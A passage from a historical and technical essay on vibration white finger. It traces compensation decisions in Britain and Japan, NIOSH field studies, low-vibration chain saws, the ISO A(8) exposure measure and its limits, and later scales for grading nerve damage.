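Taylor himself had tried to find the missing test. From 1968 his team cooled and warmed workers' fingers, measured their blood flow and tested their sense of touch. Each method could tell a group of tool users from a group of controls, but none worked for individuals, because blood flow varies so much between healthy people. He thought the tests would work better if doctors repeated them on the same person over several years, but a claimant who arrived with white fingers had no earlier results for comparison.

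A test can clearly distinguish groups of workers and still be a poor way to decide who gets compensation, as figures from Canada show. The Canadian Forestry Service's *Proceedings of an International Symposium on Vibration White Finger Disease* (1983) include a study of tree fellers who used chain saws in British Columbia. After a cold-water test, fingers were slow to rewarm in 72 per cent of the fellers who reported white fingers and in 18 per cent of control workers without symptoms. About 45 per cent of the fellers had the disease. If a board used this test on 100 such men, it would correctly identify 32 of the 45 with white finger, miss 13, and wrongly diagnose 10 of the 55 without it.

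X-ray images of the arteries gave firmer evidence. Doctors obtained usable images of 68 finger arteries in 14 men who worked at fixed grinding machines. Half of the arteries had blockages, and every man had at least one. But the procedure was too invasive for routine use, and Taylor did not recommend it for checking workers.

The Council's position was weak because the law did not require an objective test. It allowed officials to establish *or presume* that the work was responsible, and a presumption can be based on evidence about groups.

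*The Lancet* argued in 1970 that someone would have to judge each case, but that there was "nothing new in that". Courts were already making such judgements. Bednall (1989), in *Occupational Exposure to Hand-Arm Vibration*, notes that civil courts had accepted since 1946 that vibration caused white finger. In 1973 a worker successfully sued Vauxhall Motors, and Taylor expected more such claims because the state scheme had turned workers away. By 1977, eight other European countries, including Sweden, Italy and West Germany, recognised white finger as an occupational disease.

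### The doubling rule

The Council now uses its doubling rule to presume a cause without an individual test. Work counts as the more likely cause if the exposure more than doubles the risk.

The rule treats a claimant as if someone had picked him at random from all the exposed people with the disease, so the share of their cases due to the exposure becomes his own probability of causation:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk.

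In Massimo Bovenzi's 1994 study of Italian stone workers, 30 per cent of the workers and 4.3 per cent of the controls had white finger, a relative risk of about 7. The probability of causation is therefore 6/7, or about 86 per cent, which means that about 4 of every 30 stone workers with white finger would have had it anyway.

This calculation uses prevalence in place of risk because Bovenzi counted existing cases rather than new ones. The prevalence ratio is close to the relative risk only if the condition lasts about as long in both groups and injured people are no more likely than others to leave their jobs. If injured stone workers had already left the trade, the true relative risk would be higher than 7.

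The formula also assumes that the groups differ only in their exposure. If the stone workers were older or smoked more, some of the excess cases would have another cause. The estimate is imprecise too, because there were only about 11 cases among the 258 controls and chance could have shifted that number. A rough calculation gives a relative risk between about 4 and 13, and a probability of causation between about 74 and 92 per cent.

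Two further assumptions are less obvious. The 86 per cent figure is a group average, so it is too high for someone who started last year and probably too low for someone who has drilled stone for thirty years. The formula also does not count a worker as harmed if vibration gave him white fingers ten years early but he would have developed them by now anyway.

Even so, the result is far above one half. A scheme that paid every stone worker with white finger would be wrong about roughly one in seven, while one that refused them all for lack of individual proof would be wrong about the other six. The Council's refusals therefore prevented some wrong payments but led to many more wrong refusals.

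The rule is crude near the threshold. Nobody qualifies at a relative risk of 1.9, where work causes 47 per cent of cases, but everybody qualifies at 2.1, where it causes 52 per cent. The result also depends on the background rate. If that rate is 5 per cent, the prevalence must exceed 10 per cent, but if a looser definition raises the background rate to 10 per cent, the prevalence must exceed 20 per cent.

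Such a rule also requires studies of the workers it would cover. In 2023 the Council found little or no such research on people who use several tools that may vibrate as strongly as those already on its list.

The Council still refused in 1975, although it had seen the following research before publication. Taylor found naturally occurring white fingers in 6.3 per cent of his 365 control workers. The surveys that he and Peter Pelmear, a works doctor, published that year found white finger caused by vibration in 52 per cent of workers at fixed grinding machines and 22 per cent of those with hand-held grinders. Compared with the rate in his controls, those rates imply probabilities of causation of about 88 and 71 per cent.

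### What changed by 1981

At first the government saw no reason to reopen the question. Hansard (1977) records a minister saying he knew of no developments that invalidated the Council's findings. By December 1979 ministers had changed their minds and asked the Council to look again in view of new evidence, this time only at white finger (Hansard, 1979).

In its own history, the Council attributes its 1981 recommendation to the combined research, particularly Taylor and Pelmear's *Vibration White Finger in Industry* (1975). The Council had already seen that work in 1975, so new data alone are unlikely to explain the recommendation. The book also included a scale of severity, which allowed the Council to recommend benefit for only the worst cases.

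| Stage | Fingers | Effect on work and home life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No whitening; some people have tingling or numbness | None |
| 1 | One or more fingertips turn white | None |
| 2 | One or more fingers turn white and numb, usually only in winter | Slight at home, none at work |
| 3 | Extensive whitening, frequent in summer as well as winter | Definite at work and at home; the person restricts hobbies |
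| 4 | As stage 3, in most fingers | Severe enough that the person changes occupation |

According to the Tribunal of Commissioners' *R(I) 2/06* (2006), a later ruling on benefit claims, the Council recommended benefit for the advanced stages of this scale, in which attacks happen all year round, and only for people in occupations that used particular high-risk tools and processes.

This dealt with several of the objections of 1954. The definition excluded trivial cases, and a list of tools determined which jobs qualified. The restriction to severe cases probably helped with attribution too. *Vibration Syndrome* (1983), a bulletin from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), estimates that attacks grow steadily worse over the years in only 1 to 3 per cent of people with Raynaud's phenomenon.

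The Council never found the objective test it had wanted, and in 2006 the Tribunal of Commissioners noted that there still was none. The Council seems to have dropped the requirement rather than met it. It was not very open about its grounds, since the 1981 report did not set out the epidemiological evidence behind its list of tools.

Assessors rated disablement by judgement, which the Council had resisted in 1970 and 1975. They could compare a claimant's hand with a schedule of injuries that put the loss of a thumb at 30 per cent and of an index finger at 14 per cent. One former miner in the 2006 case, who had worked underground for about 38 years, was assessed at 7 per cent, the same as for the loss of a ring finger. The Tribunal accepted that assessors might be unable to explain exactly why they chose one figure over another a point or two away.

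### The wait for money

The Council gave ministers its report on 7 July 1981 and published it that September (Hansard, 1982). The following May the government accepted the recommendation in principle, but the regulations would depend on "the availability of resources" (Hansard, 1982). When a member of Parliament asked in December 1982 how many people had the disease, the minister answered that precise information was not available (Hansard, 1982). The government was thus delaying the benefit until it could afford it, without knowing how many people might claim it.

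The money became available in January 1984, when the minister promised regulations early the next year (Hansard, 1984). In the same answer he rejected a scheme of "individual proof", under which people could have claimed for diseases not on the list. The Council had proposed a limited version. The minister saw its attractions but thought it would cost too much to run for the benefit it brought. He also refused to backdate additions to the list automatically.

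Officials were still drafting the white finger regulations in January 1985, according to Hansard (1985), and the regulations took effect on 1 April. To qualify, a person with all five digits on a hand had to have attacks throughout the year in at least three of them, with whitening that reached beyond the fingertips. The rules excluded people whose fingers turned white only in winter and people who had numb, clumsy hands but no whitening. Later governments were slow to cover the second group.

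The Council recommended benefit 31 years after the first request in 1950, and the delay over money that followed lasted less than four years.

### Japan listed the disease first and standardised the tests later

Japan recognised the disease as occupational without waiting for an objective test. Doctors there had described it in railway workshops in 1933 and among miners in 1939. *Research into Hand-Arm Vibration Syndrome and Its Prevention in Japan* (Yamada and Sakakibara, 1994) reports that a new labour law of 1947 listed 28 occupational diseases, including illness from severe vibration, and that this entry named work with pneumatic rock drills and riveters. The entry was based on Japanese and European reports from before the Second World War, so Japan acted on evidence that was largely available to Britain too.

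Chain saws reached Japanese forestry in the late 1950s. Severe cases of hand-arm vibration syndrome soon appeared in the national forests of central Japan, where workers called it "white waxy disease". The Ministry of Labor recognised the disease in private forestry workers in May 1965, and the government's personnel agency did the same for state employees in 1966. Recognition came less than ten years after the saws arrived.

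The ministry issued its first guideline on how to examine patients in 1971, 24 years after it first listed the disease. The guideline covered circulation, nerves, muscles and joints, and included a questionnaire. The ministry revised it in 1976. Doctors were therefore still working out how to diagnose the disease more consistently after workers had gained legal recognition.

The drawback of this approach was that a broad list can include symptoms that the exposure does not cause, which people then have to argue about later. The 1947 entry covered nerve, joint and muscle damage, which Britain's 1985 definition left out, but it also included fatigue, poor sleep and indigestion. Japanese researchers argued for decades over whether vibration harmed only the hand and arm or disturbed the whole body through the nervous system. Official treatment guidelines in 1986 and a Supreme Court decision in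 1990 both followed the narrower view.

### NIOSH looks for the missing American cases

In the United States, Pecora's survey of 1960 had suggested that the disease was nearly extinct, so the immediate question was whether it was common at all. NIOSH set up a vibration programme in 1971. Douglas Reynolds, its chief engineer for hand-arm vibration, describes the plan in *10th International Conference on Hand-Arm Vibration* (Reynolds, 2004). The programme would find out who was exposed, build a test laboratory, study workers there and on site, and then write criteria that could become safety standards.

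In 1975 NIOSH hosted an international conference in Cincinnati, where participants concluded that Pecora's finding was probably wrong. NIOSH was short of money and qualified staff, so it paused its research on whole-body vibration to concentrate on the hand. Taylor came from Scotland to lead the medical work. A team of 22 turned a 45-foot trailer into a travelling clinic and began taking it to workplaces in January 1978. At each site, doctors examined the workers while engineers measured the tools.

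| Site | Workers examined | Prevalence of white finger | Latent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two iron foundries in the Midwest | 385, including the shipyard | Nearly 50% | 1 to 2.4 years |
| Navy shipyard, Philadelphia | See above | 20% | 19 years |
| Uranium mine, New Mexico | 134 | 17% | 4.5 years |
| Limestone quarries, Bedford | 50 | 80% | Not reported |

The foundry and shipyard study was the most careful part. Its controls worked at the same sites but had never used vibrating tools. NIOSH did not tell the examining doctor which group a worker belonged to, although some workers may have revealed this when he interviewed them. NIOSH's *Vibration White Finger Disease in U.S. Workers Using Pneumatic Chipping and Grinding* (1982) compared 235 tool users with 72 controls. The 1983 bulletin gives results for 205 users and 63 controls, after excluding people with other illnesses that can whiten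 the fingers.

White finger affected 47 per cent of the foundry workers in that comparison, 19 per cent of the shipyard workers and none of the controls. With a background rate of 5 per cent, a group of 63 people would have about a 4 per cent chance (0.95⁶³) of containing no cases, so the exclusions probably removed some controls who would otherwise have counted as cases. But the exclusions cannot explain the difference between the groups, because even against a 5 per cent background rate the foundry figure gives a relative risk above 9.

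In the foundries, prevalence also rose with time on the job, from 31 per cent of people with up to a year and a half of exposure to 71 per cent of those with more than three years. We would expect this if the tools were responsible.

NIOSH could not explain why white finger took about 2 years to appear in the foundries but 17 in the shipyard, although both groups used chipping hammers and grinders. One theory was that the two groups worked differently. The usual order of symptoms is clearer in the slower shipyard cases, where tingling appeared after 9 years on average, numbness after 12 and whitening after 17. A further 45 per cent of the shipyard workers had tingling or numbness without whitening.

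In the foundries, 83 per cent of workers had some symptoms, as did 64 per cent in the shipyards, but only 5 per cent of either group had reached stage 3, with extensive attacks in summer as well as winter. The British rules of 1985 would not have covered most of the workers with symptoms.

The study also showed how incomplete official records were. In 1979 a national system for recording work injuries and illnesses contained fewer than 39 cases that might have been this disease, but NIOSH found 69 people with white fingers in two foundries. NIOSH attributed the low count to workers, who seldom reported attacks that came and went in the early morning, and to doctors, who mostly did not know how to recognise the condition. Taylor told the 1982 symposium in Vancouver that many workers thought their white fingers came from poor circulation and had never connected them with the tool.

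The later Bedford study was smaller because the industry had shrunk. Taylor and colleagues report that 4,000 people worked in 40 Indiana quarries in 1918, compared with 300 to 400 in ten quarries in 1978. Only 50 employees remained in the Bedford area. The figure of 80 per cent came from 30 stonecutters, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Those with the disease had lost sensitivity to touch, pain and temperature, much as the workers in Hamilton's study had.

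The team could now measure the hammer's vibration, which Leake had been unable to do in 1918. Acceleration was more than twice as high on the chisel as on the barrel, which fits the old complaint that the left hand suffered most. Both measurements exceeded the limits in a draft international standard. Taylor and colleagues called for an immediate redesign of the hammer.

In its 1983 bulletin, NIOSH told doctors, employers and workers that the disease was serious and badly under-reported. It recommended redesigned tools, regular medical examinations and a ten-minute break after each hour of continuous use. It did not recommend a safe exposure limit, because it thought the data were too weak. In 1984 NIOSH stopped all its vibration research for lack of money and did not resume it until 2000.

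## 1970 to 2005: from safer saws to legal exposure limits

The Forestry Commission, which ran Britain's state forests, began to replace its chain saws in 1970, the year of the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's second refusal. The saws had injured nearly all the Commission's sawyers at one forest. To replace them, the Commission only had to know that the saws were causing the disease and that manufacturers could make them vibrate less. Nobody had to work out which man's white fingers were due to the saw, or how much vibration was safe.

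### A safer chain saw

In the second half of the 1960s, British forestry workers went from using a chain saw for about an hour a day to nearly six. William Taylor examined sawyers at three forests and reported the results in his thesis, *Raynaud's phenomenon of occupational origin*.

| Forest | Sawyers examined | Average years of sawing | Prevalence of white finger | Average latent period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
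| Thetford, Norfolk | 56 | 7.3 | 90% | 2.8 years |
| Kielder, Northumberland | 38 | 5.9 | 69% | 3.6 years |
| Dumfries, Scotland | 29 | 4.3 | 49% | 3.0 years |

Ten of the 110 unexposed men at the same forests had white fingers. Thetford is the southernmost of the three forests, so a colder climate is unlikely to explain its high rate. The Thetford men had been sawing the longest.

In 1969 the Commission called the saw manufacturers to a meeting and asked for a new design. The saw handles at Thetford shook with an acceleration of 200 to 400 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the Commission wanted less than 60. For comparison, a falling object accelerates at about 10 m/s². The usual way to protect the hands is to separate the handle from the vibrating part of the tool. *Vibration Exposure and Prevention in the United States* (Wasserman, 1994) compares this to fitting small shock absorbers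 between them. The new saws arrived between June and December 1970, and those at Thetford measured 15 to 25 m/s².

Taylor examined the same sawyers every January from 1970 to 1976. Among the men he saw in both 1971 and 1976, the number with white fingers fell from 36 to 26, and the number with severe disease fell from 21 to 2. (He gives the group's size as 40, but his counts add up to 41.) The healthy worker effect probably does not explain the improvement. Of 54 sawyers he had first seen in December 1969, 52 still worked in the area in 1976, and the other two had not left because of their hands. However, Taylor had no comparison group that kept the old saws, so milder winters or shorter hours may also have helped.

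The men's sense of touch did not recover. Between 1972 and 1976 it got worse in 4 of 37 men and better in only one. In 1975 Taylor had found deterioration in 18 of 44, so the test was probably not very reliable, but neither result suggests that the nerves were healing.

The best evidence comes from the men who had only used the new saws. By 1976 none of them had white fingers, though two had tingling hands. With the old saws, the first white fingertip had taken about three years to appear, so we would expect some cases after five years if the new saws were nearly as harmful. Taylor pointed out that this result could not show that the saws were safe for a working life of 30 years.

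British experts published their first draft limits for hand-arm vibration in 1975, five years after the saws changed. Taylor thought the Commission's experience with the old and new saws was the most valuable evidence available for setting those limits. Changing the saws had therefore helped establish the relation between dose and disease, which nobody had settled beforehand.

The Commission was well placed to act because it employed the men, bought the saws and could choose between suppliers. Reynolds notes that American and European manufacturers were already developing anti-vibration saws by the early 1960s. Low-vibration pneumatic tools came later. The Swedish company Atlas Copco brought out a range of them in 1980.

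Anti-vibration saws did not always prevent white finger. Researchers in British Columbia followed 71 tree fellers, some of whom used such saws, and found that its prevalence rose from 51 per cent in 1979–80 to 58 per cent in 1984–85, according to the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council. These men cut very large trees with large saws. In Finland, where the new saws were lighter and vibrated less, the prevalence of white finger among forestry workers fell from 40 per cent in 1972 to 5 per cent in 1990.

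### Shorter hours in Japan

The Finnish figures come from *Prevention, Clinical, and Pathophysiological Research on Vibration Syndrome* (Yamada, Sakakibara and colleagues, 1993), which mainly describes what happened in Japan's national forests. In 1965, 5.6 per cent of chain saw workers there had white finger, compared with 0.6 per cent of workers not exposed to vibration. But at the forest office where men sawed for longest, the figure was 60 per cent.

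Early saws were hard to improve, so the researchers recommended limiting how long workers used them. From 1970, an agreement between the National Forest Agency and the union limited each worker to running a saw for ten minutes at a stretch, two hours a day and 150 days a year. After two days of sawing, he had to spend the next day on other manual work. Workers were paid by the piece, so the limits reduced their earnings, and they accepted the limits only after long discussion. Five years later they succeeded in ending seasonal employment, and piecework ended five years after that.

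In 1973 the researchers compared workers in forests where the limits were fully applied with workers in forests where they were not. Complaints affected 29 per cent of the first group and 51 per cent of the second. Among people who had started sawing after 1970, the figures were 12 and 26 per cent. Workers were not assigned to the groups at random, and offices that enforced the limits may have been more careful in other ways. Still, injuries from earlier years are unlikely to explain the gap among newcomers.

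The number of new cases rose again in 1974, and the Agency began to enforce the limits everywhere. It also brought in better saws, including remote-controlled models that workers clamped to the trunk. These slowed felling by 30 per cent, and some engineers considered them a step backwards. From 1977 the Ministry of Labor required all saw makers to keep vibration below about 30 m/s². Officials recognised 558 new cases among 12,000 national forest workers in 1969, 31 in 1980 and 2 in 1990. Cases in private forestry, where the rules were harder to apply, did not peak until 1978, when there were 1,431.

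These figures count officially recognised cases, so they partly reflect how readily officials accepted claims. The forests also introduced heated huts, regular medical checks and a ban on sawing after the age of 55, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to shorter hours. But the limits were in force before the saws had improved much, and Yamada and colleagues credit the limits with most of the early progress.

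### How vibration became a dose

Japan had limited the hours that workers could use a saw, while Britain had restricted the saws themselves. To compare the two approaches, or to write one rule for every kind of tool, officials needed a measure that combined the strength of the vibration with its duration, but there was no agreement on how to combine them. In 1975 a British committee and an international one both proposed limits that depended on frequency, the number of vibrations per second (hertz, or Hz). For a tool vibrating at 125 Hz and used for two and a half hours a day, the British draft allowed 80 m/s² and the international draft about 21 m/s².

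The measure that prevailed came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for industry. ISO (1986) set out uniform methods so that researchers could compare exposures, and it revised the method in 2001 as ISO 5349-1. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Mechanical Vibration* (2007) reproduces the 2001 text in full. An engineer fixes a small sensor to the tool close to where the worker grips it and measures acceleration along the handle, across it, and in line with the hand. Because the handle moves back and forth, its accelerations would average out to zero, so the instrument squares them, averages the squares, and takes the square root.

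The instrument also gives less weight to higher frequencies, a step called *frequency weighting*. It multiplies vibration at 12.5 Hz by about 0.96, at 125 Hz by about 0.13 and at 500 Hz by about 0.03. If an old saw vibrated at 300 m/s², all of it at 125 Hz, its weighted value would be 38 m/s². This is why the figures for tools in modern guidance look so much lower than Taylor's.

The engineer then combines the three directions into one figure:

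*a* = √(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ² + *a*_z²).

A tool with weighted values of 2, 3 and 6 m/s² therefore has a total of 7 m/s². Finally, the daily vibration exposure, A(8), spreads this over a standard working day:

A(8) = *a* × √(*T* / 8),

where *T* is the number of hours for which the worker's hands are actually on the vibrating tool. The square root means that time counts for less than strength. Halving the vibration halves A(8), but to get the same result by shortening the exposure, the worker has to use the tool for a quarter of the time. Japan's limit of two hours would thus halve the exposure of someone who had been sawing for eight, while the new saws at Thetford cut the raw vibration to about a tenth.

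Consider a worker who breaks up roads with a tool that vibrates at 14 m/s², a fairly high figure that about a quarter of road breakers would exceed. Under current British law his employer must act once his A(8) reaches 2.5 m/s² (the exposure action value) and must not let it go above 5 m/s² (the exposure limit value). Rearranging the formula gives the time he needs to reach each level:

action value: *T* = 8 × (2.5 / 14)² = 0.26 hours, or about 15 minutes;

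limit value: *T* = 8 × (5 / 14)² = 1.02 hours, or about one hour.

The limit is twice the action value, but a worker takes four times as long to reach it with the same tool. Someone using a typical modern chain saw, which vibrates at 7 m/s², reaches the action value in about an hour and the limit in about four. Six hours of use a day, which was usual for the Thetford men in the 1960s, would still exceed the limit with a modern saw.

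If a worker uses several tools, the engineer multiplies each squared value by the time spent on that tool and adds up the results. In an example from the 2001 standard, someone uses a tool at 2 m/s² for an hour, another at 3.5 m/s² for three hours and a third at 10 m/s² for half an hour. The A(8) is 3.4 m/s², and the half hour with the third tool accounts for more than half of the squared total. To reduce this person's exposure, an employer should start with the third tool, although it is used for the shortest time.

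These results are less precise than they look. According to the standard, even a careful engineer would struggle to determine A(8) to within 10 per cent, and an error of that size changes the permitted time by about 20 per cent. The standard is also based on an assumption that equal energy does equal harm, because there were few data on how daily hours affect health.

### How many years until a tenth of the group is ill?

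To choose a limit, regulators also needed to know how much disease a given A(8) would cause. An annex to the 2001 standard estimates how many years of regular work it takes for 10 per cent of a group to develop white finger:

years = 31.8 × A(8)^−1.06.

| Daily exposure, A(8) | Years until 10% have white finger |
|---|---|
| 26 m/s² | 1 |
| 14 m/s² | 2 |
| 7 m/s² | 4 |
| 5 m/s² (limit value) | 5.8 |
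| 3.7 m/s² | 8 |
| 2.5 m/s² (action value) | 12 |

The standard's table gives figures only for 26, 14, 7 and 3.7 m/s², and the formula is meant to fill the gaps between them. The action value lies outside this range, so the figure of 12 years is an extrapolation.

Nilsson and colleagues trace the evidence behind the formula to seven studies published between 1946 and 1977, in which 30 to 70 per cent of workers had white finger. The workers worked 9 to 12 hours a day with few breaks, and their A(8) was between 9 and 20 m/s², so even the lowest exposure was more than three times the action value. The studies also used different definitions of white finger, and ISO had to apply a correction because the engineers had measured vibration only in the direction in which the tool shook most.

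The formula also treats hours and years differently. Halving the vibration is supposed to allow four times as many hours in a day but only about twice as many years in a career (2^1.06 = 2.08). It is not obvious why an extra hour today should matter less than an extra hour next year. The difference seems to come from combining two rules that researchers had developed separately.

Even if the formula is accurate, some workers whose exposure stays below the action value will develop disease. In a group exposed to just under 2.5 m/s², about one worker in ten will have white finger after 12 years, and more will have it after 30. One in ten is about twice the background rate, and the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council uses a doubling of that rate as its threshold for an occupational disease. Yet the group's exposure would never have reached the level at which the law requires their employer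 to act. At the limit value, one in ten would have white finger in less than six years.

A limit that prevented almost all disease would have to be far lower. According to the standard, symptoms are rare below an A(8) of 2 m/s², and nobody had reported any below 1. The Council cites cases after long exposure to levels between 2 and 2.5. But with a limit of 1 m/s², our road worker could use his breaker for less than two and a half minutes a day. Such a limit would in practice have banned the tool, so regulators had to weigh some injuries against the work people did with it.

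### From guideline to law

The Soviet Union had set hygiene limits for vibration by 1955, and Czechoslovakia followed in the late 1960s. In the United States, the first limits came from a professional body, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists. Its 1984 guideline, which Wasserman helped to write, allowed 4 m/s² for four to eight hours of exposure a day, 6 m/s² for two to four hours, 8 m/s² for one to two hours and 12 m/s² for less than an hour.

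The figures apply to whichever of the three directions has the strongest vibration. For the longest exposure in each time band, they correspond to an A(8) of about 4 m/s² in that direction. Combining the three directions could raise this to as much as 7 m/s², so the guideline allowed roughly as much vibration as today's British limit value, and sometimes more. The hygienists aimed to ensure that most workers rarely got beyond whitened fingertips, the first stage on Taylor and Pelmear's scale, rather than to prevent white finger altogether.

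ISO declined to set a limit in 1986 and left the decision to each country. The American National Standards Institute published a standard that year, and NIOSH followed in 1989. NIOSH did not name an acceptable level because scientists still disagreed about the frequency weighting. It asked employers to measure vibration both with and without the weighting, monitor workers' health, and reduce vibration through engineering.

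None of these American documents was a legal requirement. According to Reynolds, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets binding federal rules for workplaces, had not adopted a standard for hand-arm vibration by 2004. It appears not to have adopted one since. The road worker's employer would face a legal exposure limit in England but no federal rule specific to vibration in the United States.

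The European Union made the limits compulsory with a directive in 2002. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Vibrations in the workplace*, the directive set an action value and a limit value and included health surveillance. It refers directly to the 2001 ISO method, according to EUROMOT (2011), a European association of engine manufacturers, so that method's way of weighting vibration became part of the law. Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Vibration at Work Regulations 2005.

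### Does the measure fit the injury?

The most persistent objection is to the frequency weighting. Bovenzi, in *Epidemiological Evidence for New Frequency Weightings of Hand-Transmitted Vibration* (2012), traces it to a laboratory experiment in which ten healthy people judged how strong vibration felt at frequencies from 3 to 300 Hz. ISO extended the results to higher frequencies. The weighting therefore reflects sensation, and there is no particular reason to expect the most noticeable vibration to be the most harmful.

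Taylor had doubts about such curves in 1977. The old chain saws vibrated most strongly at about 125 Hz, where the weighting reduces vibration to an eighth of its measured value, yet nine in ten of the Thetford sawyers had white fingers. He also compared two fluorspar mines where men used similar drills for similar lengths of time. About 75 per cent of the miners were affected in one, where the drills produced more vibration above 100 Hz, and 10 per cent in the other. This is weak evidence, since the two mines may have differed in other ways, and Taylor planned to survey more mines.

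The weighting greatly affects how long people may use a tool. Suppose two tools shake equally hard, one at 12.5 Hz and the other at 125 Hz. The second has a weighted value about 7.5 times lower, so people may legally use it for about 57 times as long (7.5²). If high frequencies are as damaging as low ones, anyone relying on A(8) will judge the second tool to be much safer than it is.

Studies of workers suggest that this problem is real. Bovenzi found 21 studies from 1986 to 2010 that compared the number of cases with ISO's predictions. The model predicted too much disease in 11 studies, too little in 7 and about the right amount in only 3. The overestimates mostly involved tools with strong low-frequency vibration, such as rock drills and road breakers, while the underestimates tended to involve tools with more high-frequency vibration, such as grinders and riveting tools. Among aircraft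 workers who used riveting tools, the disease was four times as common as predicted. Poor data alone would probably not produce errors that depend so much on the type of tool.

Bovenzi then tested the alternatives on 206 Italian forestry and stone workers who did not yet have white finger. His team followed them for up to three years and calculated their exposure with four weightings. Those that gave more weight to medium and high frequencies better predicted who developed the disease. The study's weakness is its narrow range of jobs, since all but 21 of the workers were in forestry.

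Dentists are a harder case because their drills can vibrate at more than 1,000 Hz, near or beyond the top of the range covered by the ISO standard. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council cites a Finnish study in which dentists' daily exposure was below the action value, but those who had done more fillings and root canal work were more likely to have finger symptoms. Vibration may not be the cause, since gripping a small instrument tightly could also produce these symptoms.

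There are reasonable arguments for keeping the present weighting. One curve has to serve for several injuries, and the best one for blood vessels may not be the best for nerves. Some British evidence suggests that the existing weighting predicts nerve damage better than the alternatives. A change would also make decades of measurements hard to compare with new ones, and would require new limits in every country that uses the method. The present measure is also of some use. *The role of personal risk factors* reports pooled Italian data in which both white finger and nerve symptoms became more common as exposure, measured by the ISO method, increased. But NIOSH's 1989 proposal to record both the weighted and the unweighted figures would have required little extra work and given researchers far better data for settling the question.

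### Different timings, and the missing model for nerves

The meta-analysis by Nilsson and colleagues cast doubt on the ISO timings. The team screened 4,335 abstracts and kept 52 studies, 41 of them on white finger. At an A(8) of 10 m/s², the meta-analysis gave two years for nerve injury and six for white finger, while the ISO formula gives only 2.8 years for white finger. If Nilsson's team is right, the standard predicts white finger too early, and the action value protects people better than the 12-year figure implies.

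However, their estimate depends on how they adjusted studies in which the prevalence was not 10 per cent. They assumed that cases build up at a steady rate, so that a group with 20 per cent after ten years would have had 10 per cent after five. This is fairly safe for groups that have already passed 10 per cent, but much riskier for a group with, say, 3 per cent, because the researchers have to guess what will happen years later. When the calculation includes only groups that have reached 10 per cent, the ISO curve fits the data and Nilsson's does not. The older ISO formula still seems the better guide for white finger, and it is also more cautious.

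Neither curve predicts very accurately. In the meta-analysis, differences in A(8) explained only 16 per cent of the variation in white finger between studies. That calculation left out years of work, which also affect the risk, and the studies differed in climate and in how they diagnosed the disease. Even so, workplaces with the same A(8) can have very different amounts of disease, so an employer who keeps below a limit still needs to check workers' hands.

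The threefold gap between nerve injury and white finger matters more, because ISO has no formula for nerve injury. If the same ratio held at the action value and the ISO figure of 12 years for white finger is right, a tenth of the group would have nerve symptoms after about four years. This is only a rough guess, because it applies a ratio from high exposures to much lower ones and combines two models that disagree. But it suggests that regulators based the limits on the slower of the two injuries.

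### Changes up to 2026

ISO has since published guidance on sensors that workers wear on the hand, wrist or forearm, which can record exposure throughout the day. It treats these as a supplement to measurements on the tool. ISO is also revising its rules for how manufacturers test the vibration of new tools, and has sent a draft to its member bodies for comment.

The largest addition concerns shocks. A nail gun or a riveting hammer delivers separate blows, and averaging them over time can make a few violent blows look like mild, steady shaking. The 2001 standard covered repeated shocks only provisionally, because nobody fully understood how the body responds to them. ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2025), a third part added to the standard that December, sets out how to measure shocks separately. The new part covers the same frequency range as the 2001 text. ISO notes that shocks often contain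 a lot of energy at higher frequencies and that reporting it can be valuable, but does not require it.

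## 1985 to 2026: health surveillance and whether the disease declined

The 2005 regulations required British employers to check workers' hands as well as limit their exposure to vibration. By then specialists had long agreed that doctors should grade both nerve damage and white fingers, but state benefit still covered only white fingers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the regulations, relies mainly on benefit claims to track the disease. HSE's *Hand-arm vibration in Great Britain* reports 1,210 new benefit cases in 2010 and 205 in 2025. Some of that fall probably reflects a real decline in the disease, but these figures don't show how much.

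### A separate scale for nerve damage

Taylor and Pelmear's 1975 scale placed a worker whose fingers were numb but never turned white at stage 0. Specialists revised the scale in Stockholm in 1986. They kept four stages of white finger, removed the descriptions of disability and made the stages depend less on the season, as *The Stockholm Workshop scale for the classification of cold-induced Raynaud's phenomenon* (1987) explains. They also agreed to grade nerve damage separately.

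*Sensorineural stages of the hand-arm vibration syndrome* (1987) sets out the nerve scale, based on tests of 634 hands. At stage 1 the fingers sometimes go numb, with or without tingling. At stage 2 they have also lost some feeling. At stage 3 the worker has trouble telling things apart by touch or handling small objects. Someone can be at stage 3 for nerves and stage 0 for white finger, because the two kinds of damage may develop independently.

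The new scales also had faults. Some key terms in the Stockholm white-finger scale were poorly defined, and the scale did not suit every pattern of symptoms, so *Deficiencies of the Stockholm vascular grading scale for hand-arm vibration* (1997) tested it on 92 consecutive cases from one HSE office. In 2019 an international group of specialists proposed a replacement that grades white finger from photographs of attacks instead of the patient's memory. HSE's guidance still uses a modified Stockholm scale.

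Nerve symptoms tend to come first, so *Assessing the severity of the neurological component of the hand-arm vibration syndrome* (1986) suggested using numbness and loss of fine touch to judge whether a worker had the syndrome and whether it was getting worse. British benefit rules took much longer to change. In 1995 the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council recommended adding nerve damage and a longer list of tools, but the government enacted neither change, according to the Council's *Hand-arm vibration syndrome and assessment of vibration exposure* (2023). The Council repeated its advice on nerve damage in 2004, and ministers accepted it. But according to the Council's *Completion of the review of the scheduled list of prescribed diseases* (2007), the regulations were still awaiting enactment in January 2007, so nerve damage was still not covered more than twenty years after the Stockholm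 meeting.

This left out many people. In a study cited by the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council, 24 per cent of 153 gas distribution workers had white finger and 46 per cent had nerve symptoms, so at least 22 per cent had nerve symptoms without white finger. Vibration did not cause all of these cases, since numb and tingling hands are also common in people not exposed to vibration. In Bovenzi's study of Italian stone workers, 16 per cent of the controls had nerve symptoms, but the rate among the stone workers was more than double that, at 40 per cent.

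The benefit scheme now covers nerve damage, but only when it is advanced. The wording the Council proposed in 2023 requires continuous numbness or tingling and a demonstrable loss of both feeling and dexterity. This corresponds roughly to stage 3 on the Stockholm scale, which health checks are supposed to prevent anyone from reaching.

### From questionnaire to diagnosis

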